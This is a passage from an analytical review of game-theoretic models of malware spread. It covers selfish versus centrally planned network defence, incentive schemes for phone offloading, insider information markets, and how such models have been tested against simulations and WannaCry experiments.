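In the models so far, one defender decides for the whole network, but the machines on a real network often belong to different people. Each owner pays for their own protection and considers the damage to their own machine, but ignores the damage it would cause by infecting others.

Suppose two machines, A and B, have different owners. A worm breaks into an unprotected machine from outside with probability 50%, and into a protected one with probability 10%. A machine infected this way passes the worm to the other half the time. An infection costs the owner 100 and protection costs 39. The table gives the average cost to A's owner, then to B's:

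| | B protects | B does not |
|---|---|---|
| A protects | 53.5, 53.5 | 71.5, 52.5 |
| A does not | 52.5, 71.5 | 62.5, 62.5 |

A saves money by going without protection whatever B does, and the same is true of B. The only Nash equilibrium is therefore for neither to use protection, and each loses 62.5 instead of the 53.5 they would lose if both used it.

If B is protected, protecting A saves A 38 and B 18. The total benefit of 56 is well above the price of 39, but A considers only its own 38, which is below the price. If B is unprotected, protection saves A only 30, because B may still infect A. Each owner therefore has less reason to buy protection when the other has none.

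### Choosing how much to communicate

In their 2019 game, Huang and Zhu study this conflict on a network of any size. Node i chooses its weights w_ij, which set how intensively it takes data from each neighbour j. It pays for its own infection and for departing from its normal level of communication, n_ij. In the form they simulate, with x_i again for node i's probability of infection, its cost is

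J_i = ∫ from 0 to T of [α x_i + ½ d Σ_j (w_ij − n_ij)²] dt

where α is the cost of being infected and d the cost of lost communication. Each node fixes its plan at the start, so the solution is an open-loop Nash equilibrium among the nodes.

With b_j again for node j's infection rate, the equilibrium plan must satisfy

w_ij = n_ij − λ_i (1 − x_i) b_j x_j / d

or w_ij = 0 if the right-hand side is negative. The shadow price λ_i is the increase in node i's *own* future cost if it becomes slightly more likely to be infected. The factor (1 − x_i) b_j x_j is the rate at which each unit of contact with node j infects node i.

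Node i therefore cuts contact most with the neighbours most likely to be infected. But the factor 1 − x_i makes it cut contact less as its own infection becomes more likely. Suppose the normal contact level is 1, λ_i = 3, b_j = 0.04, d = 0.2, and the neighbour is 80% likely to be infected. A node that is 10% likely to be infected cuts contact by 43%, and one that is 90% likely to be infected cuts it by only 5%. The second node is probably infected already, so cutting contact protects it less, but the lost communication would harm it just as much. Its shadow price also tends to be lower, since a node that will probably catch the malware again soon gains less from being clean now.

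Nodes restore normal communication only at the horizon, when the costate falls to zero. Before that, they adjust contact smoothly and may cut a link completely for a while. If the penalty for lost communication were concave, each link would instead switch between normal contact and none.

Huang and Zhu simulated 150 nodes with an average of 7.5 neighbours each, including a few highly connected hubs. One node cut all contact with the best-connected hub but kept more than half its normal contact with a less infected neighbour. Nodes with more neighbours cut less contact. The equilibrium rule suggests this happened because the hubs were more likely to be infected already. Huang and Zhu instead attribute it to the need to keep the network working, but each node's cost includes only its own links, and every link costs the same to cut.

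### What a central planner would do differently

A central planner would minimise the sum of all the nodes' costs. The planner's rule has the same form, but the weight it gives to node i's infection also includes the harm to every node that i might infect, directly or through others. For the same course of the epidemic, this weight is never lower than the node's own, so the planner would cut at least as much contact.

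The difference can be large. Take the rates from the simulations (b = 0.04, a recovery rate of 0.1, α = 1, d = 0.2 and a horizon of 20), but assume a very large, evenly mixed network in which each node has 7.5 neighbours. Every node starts with a 16% chance of being infected. Solving the equations for both cases gives approximately:

| Who decides | Largest cut in contact | Infected at the end | Cost per node |
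|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody cuts contact | 0% | 63% | 8.8 |
| Each node for itself | 20% | 55% | 7.6 |
| Central planner | 55% | 43% | 6.9 |

The planner makes its largest cut at the start, when a cut prevents the most later infections, whereas self-interested nodes make theirs midway through, when their neighbours have become more dangerous.

In the published simulations, the equilibrium likewise always had a higher total cost than the planner's solution, and the gap widened as the cost of infection rose. But Huang and Zhu also report that infection was always lower in the equilibrium, and they conclude that self-interested nodes resist the virus better.

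That is hard to reconcile with the model, in which the planner must restrict at least some links more than the nodes do. If the planner kept every link at least as open as the nodes would, a node that switched alone to the planner's plan would not gain, because the nodes' own plans are an equilibrium. Once the others opened their links too, it would face more infection and lose further. Every node would then be at least as badly off, so the planner's total loss could not be lower. The two curves in the plot may be swapped, or the algorithm may have stopped at plans that meet the necessary conditions without being optimal.

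In this model, each node controls only what it receives, so the planner can stop an infected node from sending data only by having each receiver cut its own link. Real firewalls can also filter outgoing traffic, which would give the planner another way to prevent infections that selfish owners have no reason to prevent.

### Charging nodes for the infections of others

Huang and Zhu propose that a network operator charge each node for the infection costs of all the other nodes. If only some nodes can catch the malware from a given node, directly or through a chain of links, that node's charge covers just their costs.

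In the two-machine example, A's total would then include B's infections as well as its own. If B is protected, A's total is 68 with protection and 85 without. If B is unprotected, it is 124 with protection and 125 without. A now does better by protecting in both cases, and so does B.

The charge can leave out the other nodes' communication costs because their plans are fixed in advance, so node i cannot change those costs. If nodes reacted to the infection as they observed it, i's behaviour would affect how much contact they cut, and the charge would no longer be enough.

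The planner's best plan is always an equilibrium of the game with charges, because the charges make each node bear every cost its choices affect. But the game may have other equilibria that are worse for the network. Huang and Zhu therefore guarantee the best result only if both the equilibrium and the planner's solution exist and are unique.

In the evenly mixed example, each node has an infection cost of about 5 under the planner's plan. With 150 nodes, each would pay about 745 for the infections of the other 149, over a hundred times its own costs. The operator could refund each node a fixed sum calculated in advance. This would leave the incentives unchanged because no node could influence its refund.

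Getting the necessary information is a bigger obstacle. The paper rejects central planning partly because the planner would have to know everything. In its alternative, each node sends the operator its contact plan and predicted infection path. The operator uses these and every node's infection costs to calculate the shadow prices, which it sends back. The nodes then revise their plans, and the exchange repeats until the plans stop changing.

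The operator does not need to know each node's cost of lost communication, but it does need the links, the infection and recovery rates, the starting probabilities and the infection costs. It also has to check that nodes follow the plans they report. An owner could exaggerate the cost of an infection so that neighbours would bear the cost of being more careful. A company that owns all its machines can avoid these problems by setting their contact levels itself, so the scheme is mainly useful between organisations.

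### Paying phones to take part

An operator can also change how malware spreads by changing what it pays people to do. In *device-to-device offloading*, a phone sends a computing task to a nearby phone instead of a distant server. The operator saves bandwidth and pays the nearby phone's owner, but the direct connection can carry malware.

*Designing Security-Aware Incentives for Computation Offloading via Device-to-Device Communication* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2016) analyses a leader-follower game in which the operator sets a reward per task and each phone then decides how many tasks to accept. A phone that helps an infected one catches the malware with probability β. It then can't help anyone until it recovers, at rate δ, but it can still send out tasks and infect the phones that accept them. The infection probability is fixed, and the malware is not a player in the game.

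Each phone's strategy balances the reward for accepting tasks against its energy use and its own risk of infection. The strategy leaves out the phone's effect on the epidemic, which is negligible in a large population. As the infected share grows, phones accept fewer tasks, and above a threshold they accept none.

This caution never eradicates the malware. When the infection is nearly gone, helping is almost safe, so phones go back to accepting as many tasks as they would without malware. Xu and colleagues prove that the infection dies out only if that number of tasks, a, is at most δ/β. This condition doesn't depend on how much an infection harms the phone's owner. A more harmful infection makes phones more careful and so reduces the infected share, but it can't make a persistent infection die out.

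When malware does persist, infections and recoveries balance in the long run. If I is the infected share and a* the number of tasks that healthy phones then accept,

β a* I (1 − I) = δ I, so a* (1 − I) = δ/β

The left-hand side of the second equation is the average number of tasks done per phone, counting infected phones as zero. It does not depend on the reward. A higher reward leads healthy phones to accept more tasks, but the extra infections exactly cancel the gain. Xu and colleagues call this "less is more".

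Suppose δ/β is 4 tasks per hour, a task is worth 10 to the operator, and without malware a phone would accept as many tasks per hour as the reward per task:

| Reward per task | Tasks accepted without malware | Tasks done with malware | Operator's gain per phone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 21 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 24 |
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 20 |
| 6 | 6 | 4 | 16 |

Without malware the best reward would be 5, which would bring in 25. With malware it is 4, just low enough for the infection to die out. To find this reward, the operator has to know δ/β and how phones respond to rewards, but not which phones are infected. This is much less information than the charging scheme requires, because in a well-mixed population the operator needs to control only the total number of tasks.

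The simulations used 100 phones moving around a square. In one run, 30% of phones accepted 3 tasks per unit of time and 70% accepted 5, regardless of the risk. The predicted threshold for β/δ was 0.227, and the malware died out when β/δ was 0.2 and persisted when it was 0.4, infecting about 42% of phones, as the equations predicted. When phones chose for themselves at the reward offered, they accepted more tasks, which lowered the threshold to 0.12, so the malware persisted at 0.2.

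The predictions failed when the phones moved slowly and kept meeting the same few others, so the exact threshold is unreliable for a real network.

Later work added an attacker. Zhang, Song and Xu (2019), in *Preventing Malware Propagation in D2D Offloading Networks with Strategic Mobile Users*, set up a zero-sum differential game between the operator and the malware, in which the operator can influence participation only through rewards. Zhang and Xu (2020), in *Differential Security Game in Heterogeneous Device-to-Device Offloading Network Under Epidemic Risks*, added new arrivals and phones with different needs, and let phones stop cooperating as a precaution.

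Both papers prove that a saddle point exists and use Pontryagin's principle to derive the two sides' strategies. In the 2020 game, these strategies are bang-bang. In both papers' simulations, time-varying strategies gave the operator clearly better results than the baseline strategies. As in the phone game, the operator should still test the computed defence against the best attack on it.

Rewards are a less precise control than refusing calls, as the network does in the phone game. The operator can cut the reward at once, but the effect depends on how many owners respond. Lower pay also discourages owners of clean phones from helping, and it doesn't stop infected phones from sending out tasks.

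### Insiders who sell information

Insiders can also help an attacker out of self-interest. Hu, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Dynamic Defense Strategy against Advanced Persistent Threat with Insiders*, model a persistent attacker who buys information such as passwords from employees. They cite a 2013 US survey that attributed 23% of electronic crimes to insiders.

The model has two layers. In the first, the attacker seizes resources at rate a and the defender recaptures them at rate s, so the compromised share x changes at the rate

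dx/dt = a(1 − x) − s x

There is no contagion, since a compromised machine doesn't help the attacker take the next one. The defender's losses come from compromised resources and from recapturing them, while the attacker's come from the resources it doesn't hold and from the risk of detection. Each loss grows with the square of the quantity. The game is not zero-sum, so its solution is a Nash equilibrium.

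In the main example, the defender cares four times as much about lost resources as the attacker does about resources it has yet to seize. In the long-run equilibrium, the defender recaptures resources at the maximum rate of 1 and the attacker attacks at a rate of 0.2, which leaves a sixth of the resources compromised. If the weights are reversed, the attacker's rate is 1 and the defender's is 0.2, and five sixths of the resources are compromised.

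Hu and colleagues also let both efforts vary over time. Because each side's cost satisfies a suitable convexity condition, any pair of paths that solves Pontryagin's equations is an equilibrium, unlike in the costly-attack game. Their argument does not show that the equations have a solution.

In the computed example, the defender's effort rises to the maximum and stays there. The equations require both players' costate variables to be zero at the horizon, so both efforts should fall near the end. The algorithm instead starts each backward run from costate values that match the current efforts, which removes this final decline. The result is therefore better read as the steady middle of a long contest.

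The second layer is a market in which insiders sell information to the attacker. The attacker's demand rises with its attack rate, and the price falls as insiders sell more. Each insider's risk of being caught grows faster than their sales. At an attack rate of 0.2, the highest price anyone would pay in the model is 20, and the risk cost of the first unit is 10. If the price adjusts immediately, two competing insiders each sell 2.5 units at a price of 15.

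The insiders' rivalry helps the attacker. If the two colluded to maximise their joint profit, each would sell only 2 units, at a price of 16. With ten competing insiders, total sales would rise to 8.3 units and the price would fall to 11.7. Closer monitoring works against the attacker by raising the insiders' risk cost. Each extra unit of risk cost cuts the total sales of two insiders by half a unit, and they stop selling when it reaches 20.

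These three interests do not form a full three-way contest. The attack rate determines the demand for information, but the information doesn't speed up the attack, lower its cost or appear in the equation for x. The defender's best plan would therefore be the same without insiders. The model can be used to estimate how much information insiders would leak in response to a given attack, but not how much the defender should spend to stop the leaks. Working that out would require a model in which buying more information makes the attack more effective and the defender chooses how closely to monitor staff.

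Chen, Chen and Hong (2022) later put the three sides in a single game in *Defense for Advanced Persistent Threat with Inadvertent or Malicious Insider Threats*, comparing employees who leak on purpose with those who leak by mistake. They conclude that the defender should act more vigorously against inadvertent leaks, although it loses more to malicious insiders.

### What games of human epidemics can teach

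Research on self-interested players is most developed in the study of human disease. Researchers there often use a *mean-field game*, in which the population is so large that no individual affects the epidemic, and each person responds to the average behaviour of everyone else. Xu and colleagues model phones in the same way.

Liu and Dayanıklı (2026), in *Modeling Epidemic Spread with Strategic Vaccination and Socialization*, let people choose both how much to socialise and how fast to seek vaccination. The disease follows the SIR model across several groups with different risks and costs. A health authority issues guidelines on social contact, and each person's cost function penalises departing from them in either direction, getting vaccinated and being ill.

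Susceptible people socialise less than the guideline allows, and they cut back further when there is more infection around them or when falling ill would leave them worse off. Infected people follow their guideline exactly. They can't catch the disease again and lose nothing by infecting others, so they have no reason to socialise less than it allows.

A susceptible person seeks vaccination at the full rate while

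κ U > c

where κ is the effectiveness of vaccination, U the person's expected future cost and c the cost of vaccination. If κ is 0.1 and c is 1, people stop once they expect the rest of the epidemic to cost them less than 10. Liu and Dayanıklı prove that they stop once and never restart, the same shape as patching in the phone game.

But the two stopping times differ, because U leaves out the people whom this person might infect. Doncel, Gast and Gaujal found in earlier work that people who decide for themselves vaccinate for a shorter time than a planner would choose. In the new model, people vaccinate for longer under the same conditions if they also worry about the overall number of infections.

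The proof that an equilibrium exists requires vaccination to cost less than infection and the time horizon to be short enough. The simulations run for 80 days, but the theorem gives no figure for checking whether that is short enough. In the simulations, people trade vaccination off against socialising, and stricter rules for infected people early in an outbreak do more good than restrictions on susceptible people.

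The same free-riding occurs when machines have many separate owners. If a patch takes time or money to install, owners will tend to stop installing it too early. The case for concentrating on infected machines also applies, since an owner whose machine is already compromised gains little from protecting its neighbours. An internet provider that disconnects infected customers takes a precaution that they have little incentive to take themselves.

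Infected machines are harder to govern than infected people, however. In the human model, people know they are ill and control their own behaviour, but an owner may not know that a machine is infected, and the malware may control which others the machine contacts. A rule requiring infected machines to reduce contact works only if the provider can detect infections and enforce the rule from outside.

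The models also treat immunity differently. Liu and Dayanıklı assume it is permanent, which is reasonable over 80 days. Huang and Zhu use the SIS model for computers because machines do not acquire immunity as people do, and owners who expect reinfection have less reason to pay for a clean-up. A few hubs or a single cloud provider can also be large enough to change the course of an outbreak, and their owners will take some account of the infections that would come back to them.

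Unlike a human disease, a computer worm also has an author who can plan. An author who can predict when owners will stop patching can wait until then to do harm. An equilibrium among self-interested owners predicts how they will respond to a given infection, but it gives no upper bound on the damage from an attacker who anticipates that response.

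## How the models have been tested

A successful test of an infection game can mean one of four things: the equations match a simulated network, the defence beats simpler ones inside the model, the defence still works when a network carries it out with errors, or the model matches what happened in a real outbreak. Papers often present such results together, but a model can pass any one of these tests and fail the rest.

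### Simulated phones

Khouzani and colleagues simulated the phone game on three networks, with a patch that immunises clean phones but cannot heal infected ones. In the simplest network, 41 devices moved around at random at an average of 15 km/h and could infect each other only within 50 metres. The researchers calculated the saddle-point plans from the equations, had both sides follow them, and averaged the damage over 20 runs. They did this for seven initial infection levels, from 1% to 25% of devices.

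The average damage in the simulations was close to the calculated damage, and even closer with 123 devices. Two other rules for random movement gave similar results. Since fast devices with a short range mix almost evenly, these simulations mainly tested whether a few dozen devices are enough for the equations to be accurate.

Small outbreaks remain a problem. One percent of 41 devices is less than half a device, so the lowest starting points couldn't occur in a real network of that size. An outbreak that starts with one or two devices may die out by chance in one run and reach most of the network in the next. The paper gives only averages, which don't show an operator how much a single outbreak could differ from them.

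The second network violated the assumption of homogeneous mixing. Its 41 devices met in a pattern recorded by other researchers among people at a conference in 2005, where two people who had just met were likely to meet again soon. The damage was lower than the equations predicted at every starting point. The infection tended to stay local because infected devices often met devices they had already infected.

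The losses from patches and refused calls depend only on the defender's timetable, so the whole difference must come from fewer infected and dead phones. This result favours the defender, but it doesn't show that the cap on damage holds when contacts cluster. The simulated worm followed a killing schedule calculated for even mixing, and a worm designed for clustered contacts might do more harm, for example by keeping infected phones alive until they reach another group. The defence wasn't designed for this network either, and might have done better to refuse fewer calls against a slower infection.

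The third network was the one from the opening example, with 400 phones and 8 base stations. The phones called each other at random, which suits the equations, but each base station divided its bandwidth among the phones nearest to it, so crowding could slow both the worm and ordinary traffic. Khouzani and colleagues call the match with the equations acceptable and show it in a plot, but they don't give a number for the difference.

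In all three cases the researchers had built the network themselves and had time to estimate its contact rates, whereas a defender would have to estimate them during an outbreak.

### Small networks solved exactly

Gast and colleagues compared the equations with the exact best attack on a small network. In their example, only the worm makes choices. It spreads at a rate of 0.6, while patches immunise clean nodes and heal infected ones at a rate of 0.1 each. The worm can kill infected nodes at any rate up to 1. The game lasts 10 units of time, and the damage is the share of nodes dead at the end plus the time average of the squared share infected. According to the equations, the worm should kill no nodes until time 4.9 and then kill at the maximum rate.

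For a finite network, Gast and colleagues worked backwards from the end and found the best killing rate for every possible state. This is feasible because only the number of nodes in each condition matters. Ten nodes have 286 possible combinations of susceptible, infected, recovered and dead, and a hundred nodes have 176,851.

They then compared the exact solution with the timetable from the equations. The two did almost the same damage even with ten nodes, and the gap narrowed quickly as the network grew. The paper gives no figures for these gaps, which are visible only in an enlarged plot. The best constant killing rate did clearly less damage than the timetable and did not improve in larger networks.

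The exact solution can react to every infection and recovery, while the timetable ignores them. In this example, a worm that could observe the whole network would gain almost nothing over one following the timetable. We can't assume the same for the defender, whose patching rates were fixed here.

The value of a game calculated from the equations is not a strict upper limit on the average damage in a real network, even if every rate is correct. In the plotted example, the best worm did slightly more damage in a finite network than the equations predicted, though it did slightly less when Gast and colleagues added a running penalty for dead nodes.

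### Better than what?

Nearly every paper that compares its strategy with others reports that its own did better. This is almost inevitable when the comparison is made inside the model, because a plan that is optimal for a set of equations cannot do worse than a constant plan under the same equations. Such a comparison measures how much timing helps if the equations are right, but it is no evidence that they are. For example, Khouzani and colleagues calculated the large gain over constant defence in the phone game from the equations, not from their simulated phones.

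One score in *GTI-mSEMP Framework* can't be used to tell a good defence from a bad one. The paper compares its adaptive defence with fixed ones partly by counting how many of 1,000 nodes are still susceptible after 50 time steps, and it treats nodes that have left this group as reached by the attack. But in the model, clean nodes also leave the group when they receive immunity, at a rate of 0.05 per step, and immune nodes return to it at a baseline rate of 0.04. With no malware at all, these two flows would leave about 450 nodes susceptible after 50 steps, ignoring the few that join or fail. The paper reports 455 for its balanced fixed defence, so that run may have involved very little infection.

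Learned defences are not guaranteed to be optimal, so comparing them with other defences is more informative. However, they are usually compared with other deep Q-networks, as in Yizhou and colleagues' test of the spiking network. Shen, Shepherd and colleagues, in *Comparative DQN Improved Algorithms for Stochastic Games Based Automated Edge Intelligence Enabled*, apply three improved deep Q-networks to a game played in discrete stages. *CB-D3QN* combines such a network with a Colonel Blotto game, in which each side divides its forces among several battlefields.

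The abstract of the spiking-network paper mentions no test in which the attacker could learn the finished defence and adapt to it. The researchers could easily add one by freezing the trained defence, training a new attacker against it from scratch, and reporting the damage. Running the same test on a timetable calculated from the differential game would show whether learning had improved on the timetable. *GTI-mSEMP Framework* lets the attacker reply at every step to the adaptive defence, but tests its fixed defences only against fixed attacks.

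### Wrong clocks and wrong estimates

A timetable depends on the phones' clocks, which may disagree. Khouzani and colleagues tested the effect of clock errors on the network of randomly moving devices. They gave each clock its own random error, from a range that they widened step by step. The rise in damage of less than 9% mentioned earlier is the average over 100 runs of a four-hour game with errors of up to two hours either way.

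The rise is this small partly because damage changes slowly near the best stopping time, when another minute of defence adds as much damage as it prevents. For small errors, the extra damage grows roughly with the square of the error. In the one-variable example, where the defender should stop cleaning on day 6.64, stopping half a day early or late adds at most 3% to the damage.

This doesn't explain why errors of up to half the game did so little harm. The errors in the test were also independent, so some phones stopped early while others stopped late. To see the effect, suppose that many small teams share the cleaning in the one-variable example, each working across the whole network and following its own clock:

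| Error in the stopping time | Damage |
|---|---|
| None | 1,289 |
| All teams stop half a day early | 1,327 |
| All teams stop half a day late | 1,312 |
| All teams stop two days early | 2,957 |
| All teams stop two days late | 1,497 |
| Each team has its own random error of up to two days either way | 1,296 |

Independent clock errors of up to two days add less than 1% to the damage, because the total amount of cleaning stays the same and tapers off instead of ending abruptly. If every team stops two days early, the damage more than doubles. The 2011 test covers independent clock errors but not a wrong estimate of the infection rate, which would shift every phone's stopping time in the same direction.

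In the attacker model that Eshghi and colleagues published in 2015, errors of up to 40% in the network's estimate of the visible share changed the damage by only about 5%, averaged over 50 runs. The estimate had a new random error at each moment, with no tendency to be too high or too low.

In the example, the network halves contact when 1% of nodes are visibly infected. If its estimate of that share is 40% too low at one moment and 40% too high at the next, it cuts contact by 40% and then by 60%, so the errors cancel. A network that always underestimated the share by 40% would not halve contact until 1.7% of nodes were visibly infected. Solving the model's equations for this case gives roughly 50% more damage, if the attacker passes on the spreading version throughout. Consistent underestimates are plausible because malware that hides from the network's sensors will do so all the time.

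Eshghi and colleagues also tested errors on the attacker's side. In a network of 500 nodes, the attacker controlled five, which had to switch from the spreading version to the hidden one at the same moment. Timing errors of up to 30% of the switching time reduced the damage by 10% to 15%, so a defender can't count on poor coordination to greatly reduce the damage from such an attack.

### Real worms

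No published study seems to have fitted a differential game of infection to a real outbreak, such as Code Red, Mirai or WannaCry, or to have tested a defence calculated from such a game on real or emulated machines. The players' objectives are harder to estimate than the spread of the infection, because outbreak records show what happened but not what each side was trying to achieve. Eshghi and colleagues note that for malware designed to stay hidden, even data on its spread are hard to obtain, sometimes even years later.

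The closest evidence is for the infection equations alone, without players choosing strategies. Chernikova, Gozzi and colleagues (2022), in *Modeling Self-Propagating Malware with Epidemiological Models*, ran the WannaCry worm on 51 isolated virtual machines, all with a vulnerable version of Windows. They produced 15 outbreaks by varying the number of simultaneous scanning processes (1, 4 or 8) and the wait between scans (from half a second to 20 seconds). They counted a machine as infected from its first attempt to attack another.

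They then fitted several epidemic models to each outbreak, with a penalty for models that had more adjustable rates. In 14 of the 15 cases, the SIR model did worse than a model that adds a dormant state, in which an infected machine stops attacking for a while and later resumes. *Cyber Network Resilience against Self-Propagating Malware Attacks* (2022) introduced this model and added the state because the gaps between a machine's attacks varied widely. In the remaining case, where seven infections appeared almost at once at the end, a model with a latent state fitted best.

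The dormant state changes how fast an outbreak grows but not whether it can grow, because it doesn't change the reproduction number. The speed matters in a game with a short horizon. A defence timed using an SIR model could end while many infected machines were still dormant, a danger that also arises with sleeping sensors.

The number of infected machines is harder to explain. The worm infected between 5 and 10 machines in each outbreak, about a fifth of those it contacted. Faster scanning didn't raise the number, which averaged 8.2 with one scanning process and 6.8 with eight. In the SIR model, an outbreak that starts with one machine in 36 and stops at a fifth has a reproduction number of about 1. A small cut in contact would have stopped such an outbreak, but faster scanning should have made it much larger. Chernikova and colleagues suggest that some of the machines may have been immune,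 which fits the data better. If so, the worm spread easily among the machines it could infect, and a defender who looked only at the final count would have badly underestimated how easily it spread.

The experiment included no defender, so it can't show how patching or quarantine would have changed the outbreaks. The fitted recovery rate measures how quickly machines stopped attacking, not how quickly they were repaired.

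### What a defender could measure

Even a complete record of an outbreak's early growth leaves the infection and recovery rates uncertain. If the number of infected machines grows at a rate of 0.5 per hour while nearly all machines are clean, the infection and recovery rates could be 1 and 0.5 per hour, or 0.6 and 0.1. The reproduction number is 2 in the first case and 6 in the second, so the defender has to cut contact by half in the first case and by five sixths in the second to stop the growth. Estimating each rate requires other evidence, such as how long infected machines stay infected.

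Some quantities in the phone game are easier to measure than others:

| Quantity | How to measure it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Patching rate | Time earlier updates | An outbreak may slow the network |
| Patch's success on infected machines | Try it on infected copies in a laboratory | A new version of the worm may block it |
| Worm's contact rate | Run a captured copy on isolated machines | The attacker can change the scanning speed |
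| Share infected at the start | Inspect a random sample | Hidden malware may pass the inspection |
| Cost of refused traffic and dead machines | Use revenue and repair bills | Lost reputation has no clear price |
| Maximum killing rate | Run the destructive code in a laboratory | The attacker may not have released it yet |
| Attacker's aims and horizon | No direct measurement | A worm that is waiting can look like one that only steals |

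Sampling is least reliable early in an outbreak, when the information is most useful. If 1% of a large network is infected, a random sample of 100 machines has more than a one in three chance of containing no infected machines.

Work on a related kind of game shows how to obtain some of these numbers. Hammar (2024), in *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems*, notes that researchers had tested automated defences with proofs of optimality only by analysis or in simulation. Hammar builds a virtual copy of an organisation's infrastructure, runs attacks on it, and constructs a game from the resulting measurements and logs. A program optimises the defence in a fast simulation of that game, and Hammar then runs the defence on the virtual copy and refines it. These games proceed in discrete steps and model an intruder in one organisation's systems, not a worm spreading through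 a population.

Researchers could do the same for an infection game, using a set of machines like the one Chernikova and colleagues used. They would estimate the rates from some outbreaks, calculate when to stop quarantine and patching, and apply that timetable to new outbreaks. They could then compare the damage with the damage under the best constant defence and with the value calculated from the equations. Some runs should use a worm whose programmer knows the stopping times, since the saddle-point guarantee is meant to cover that case.
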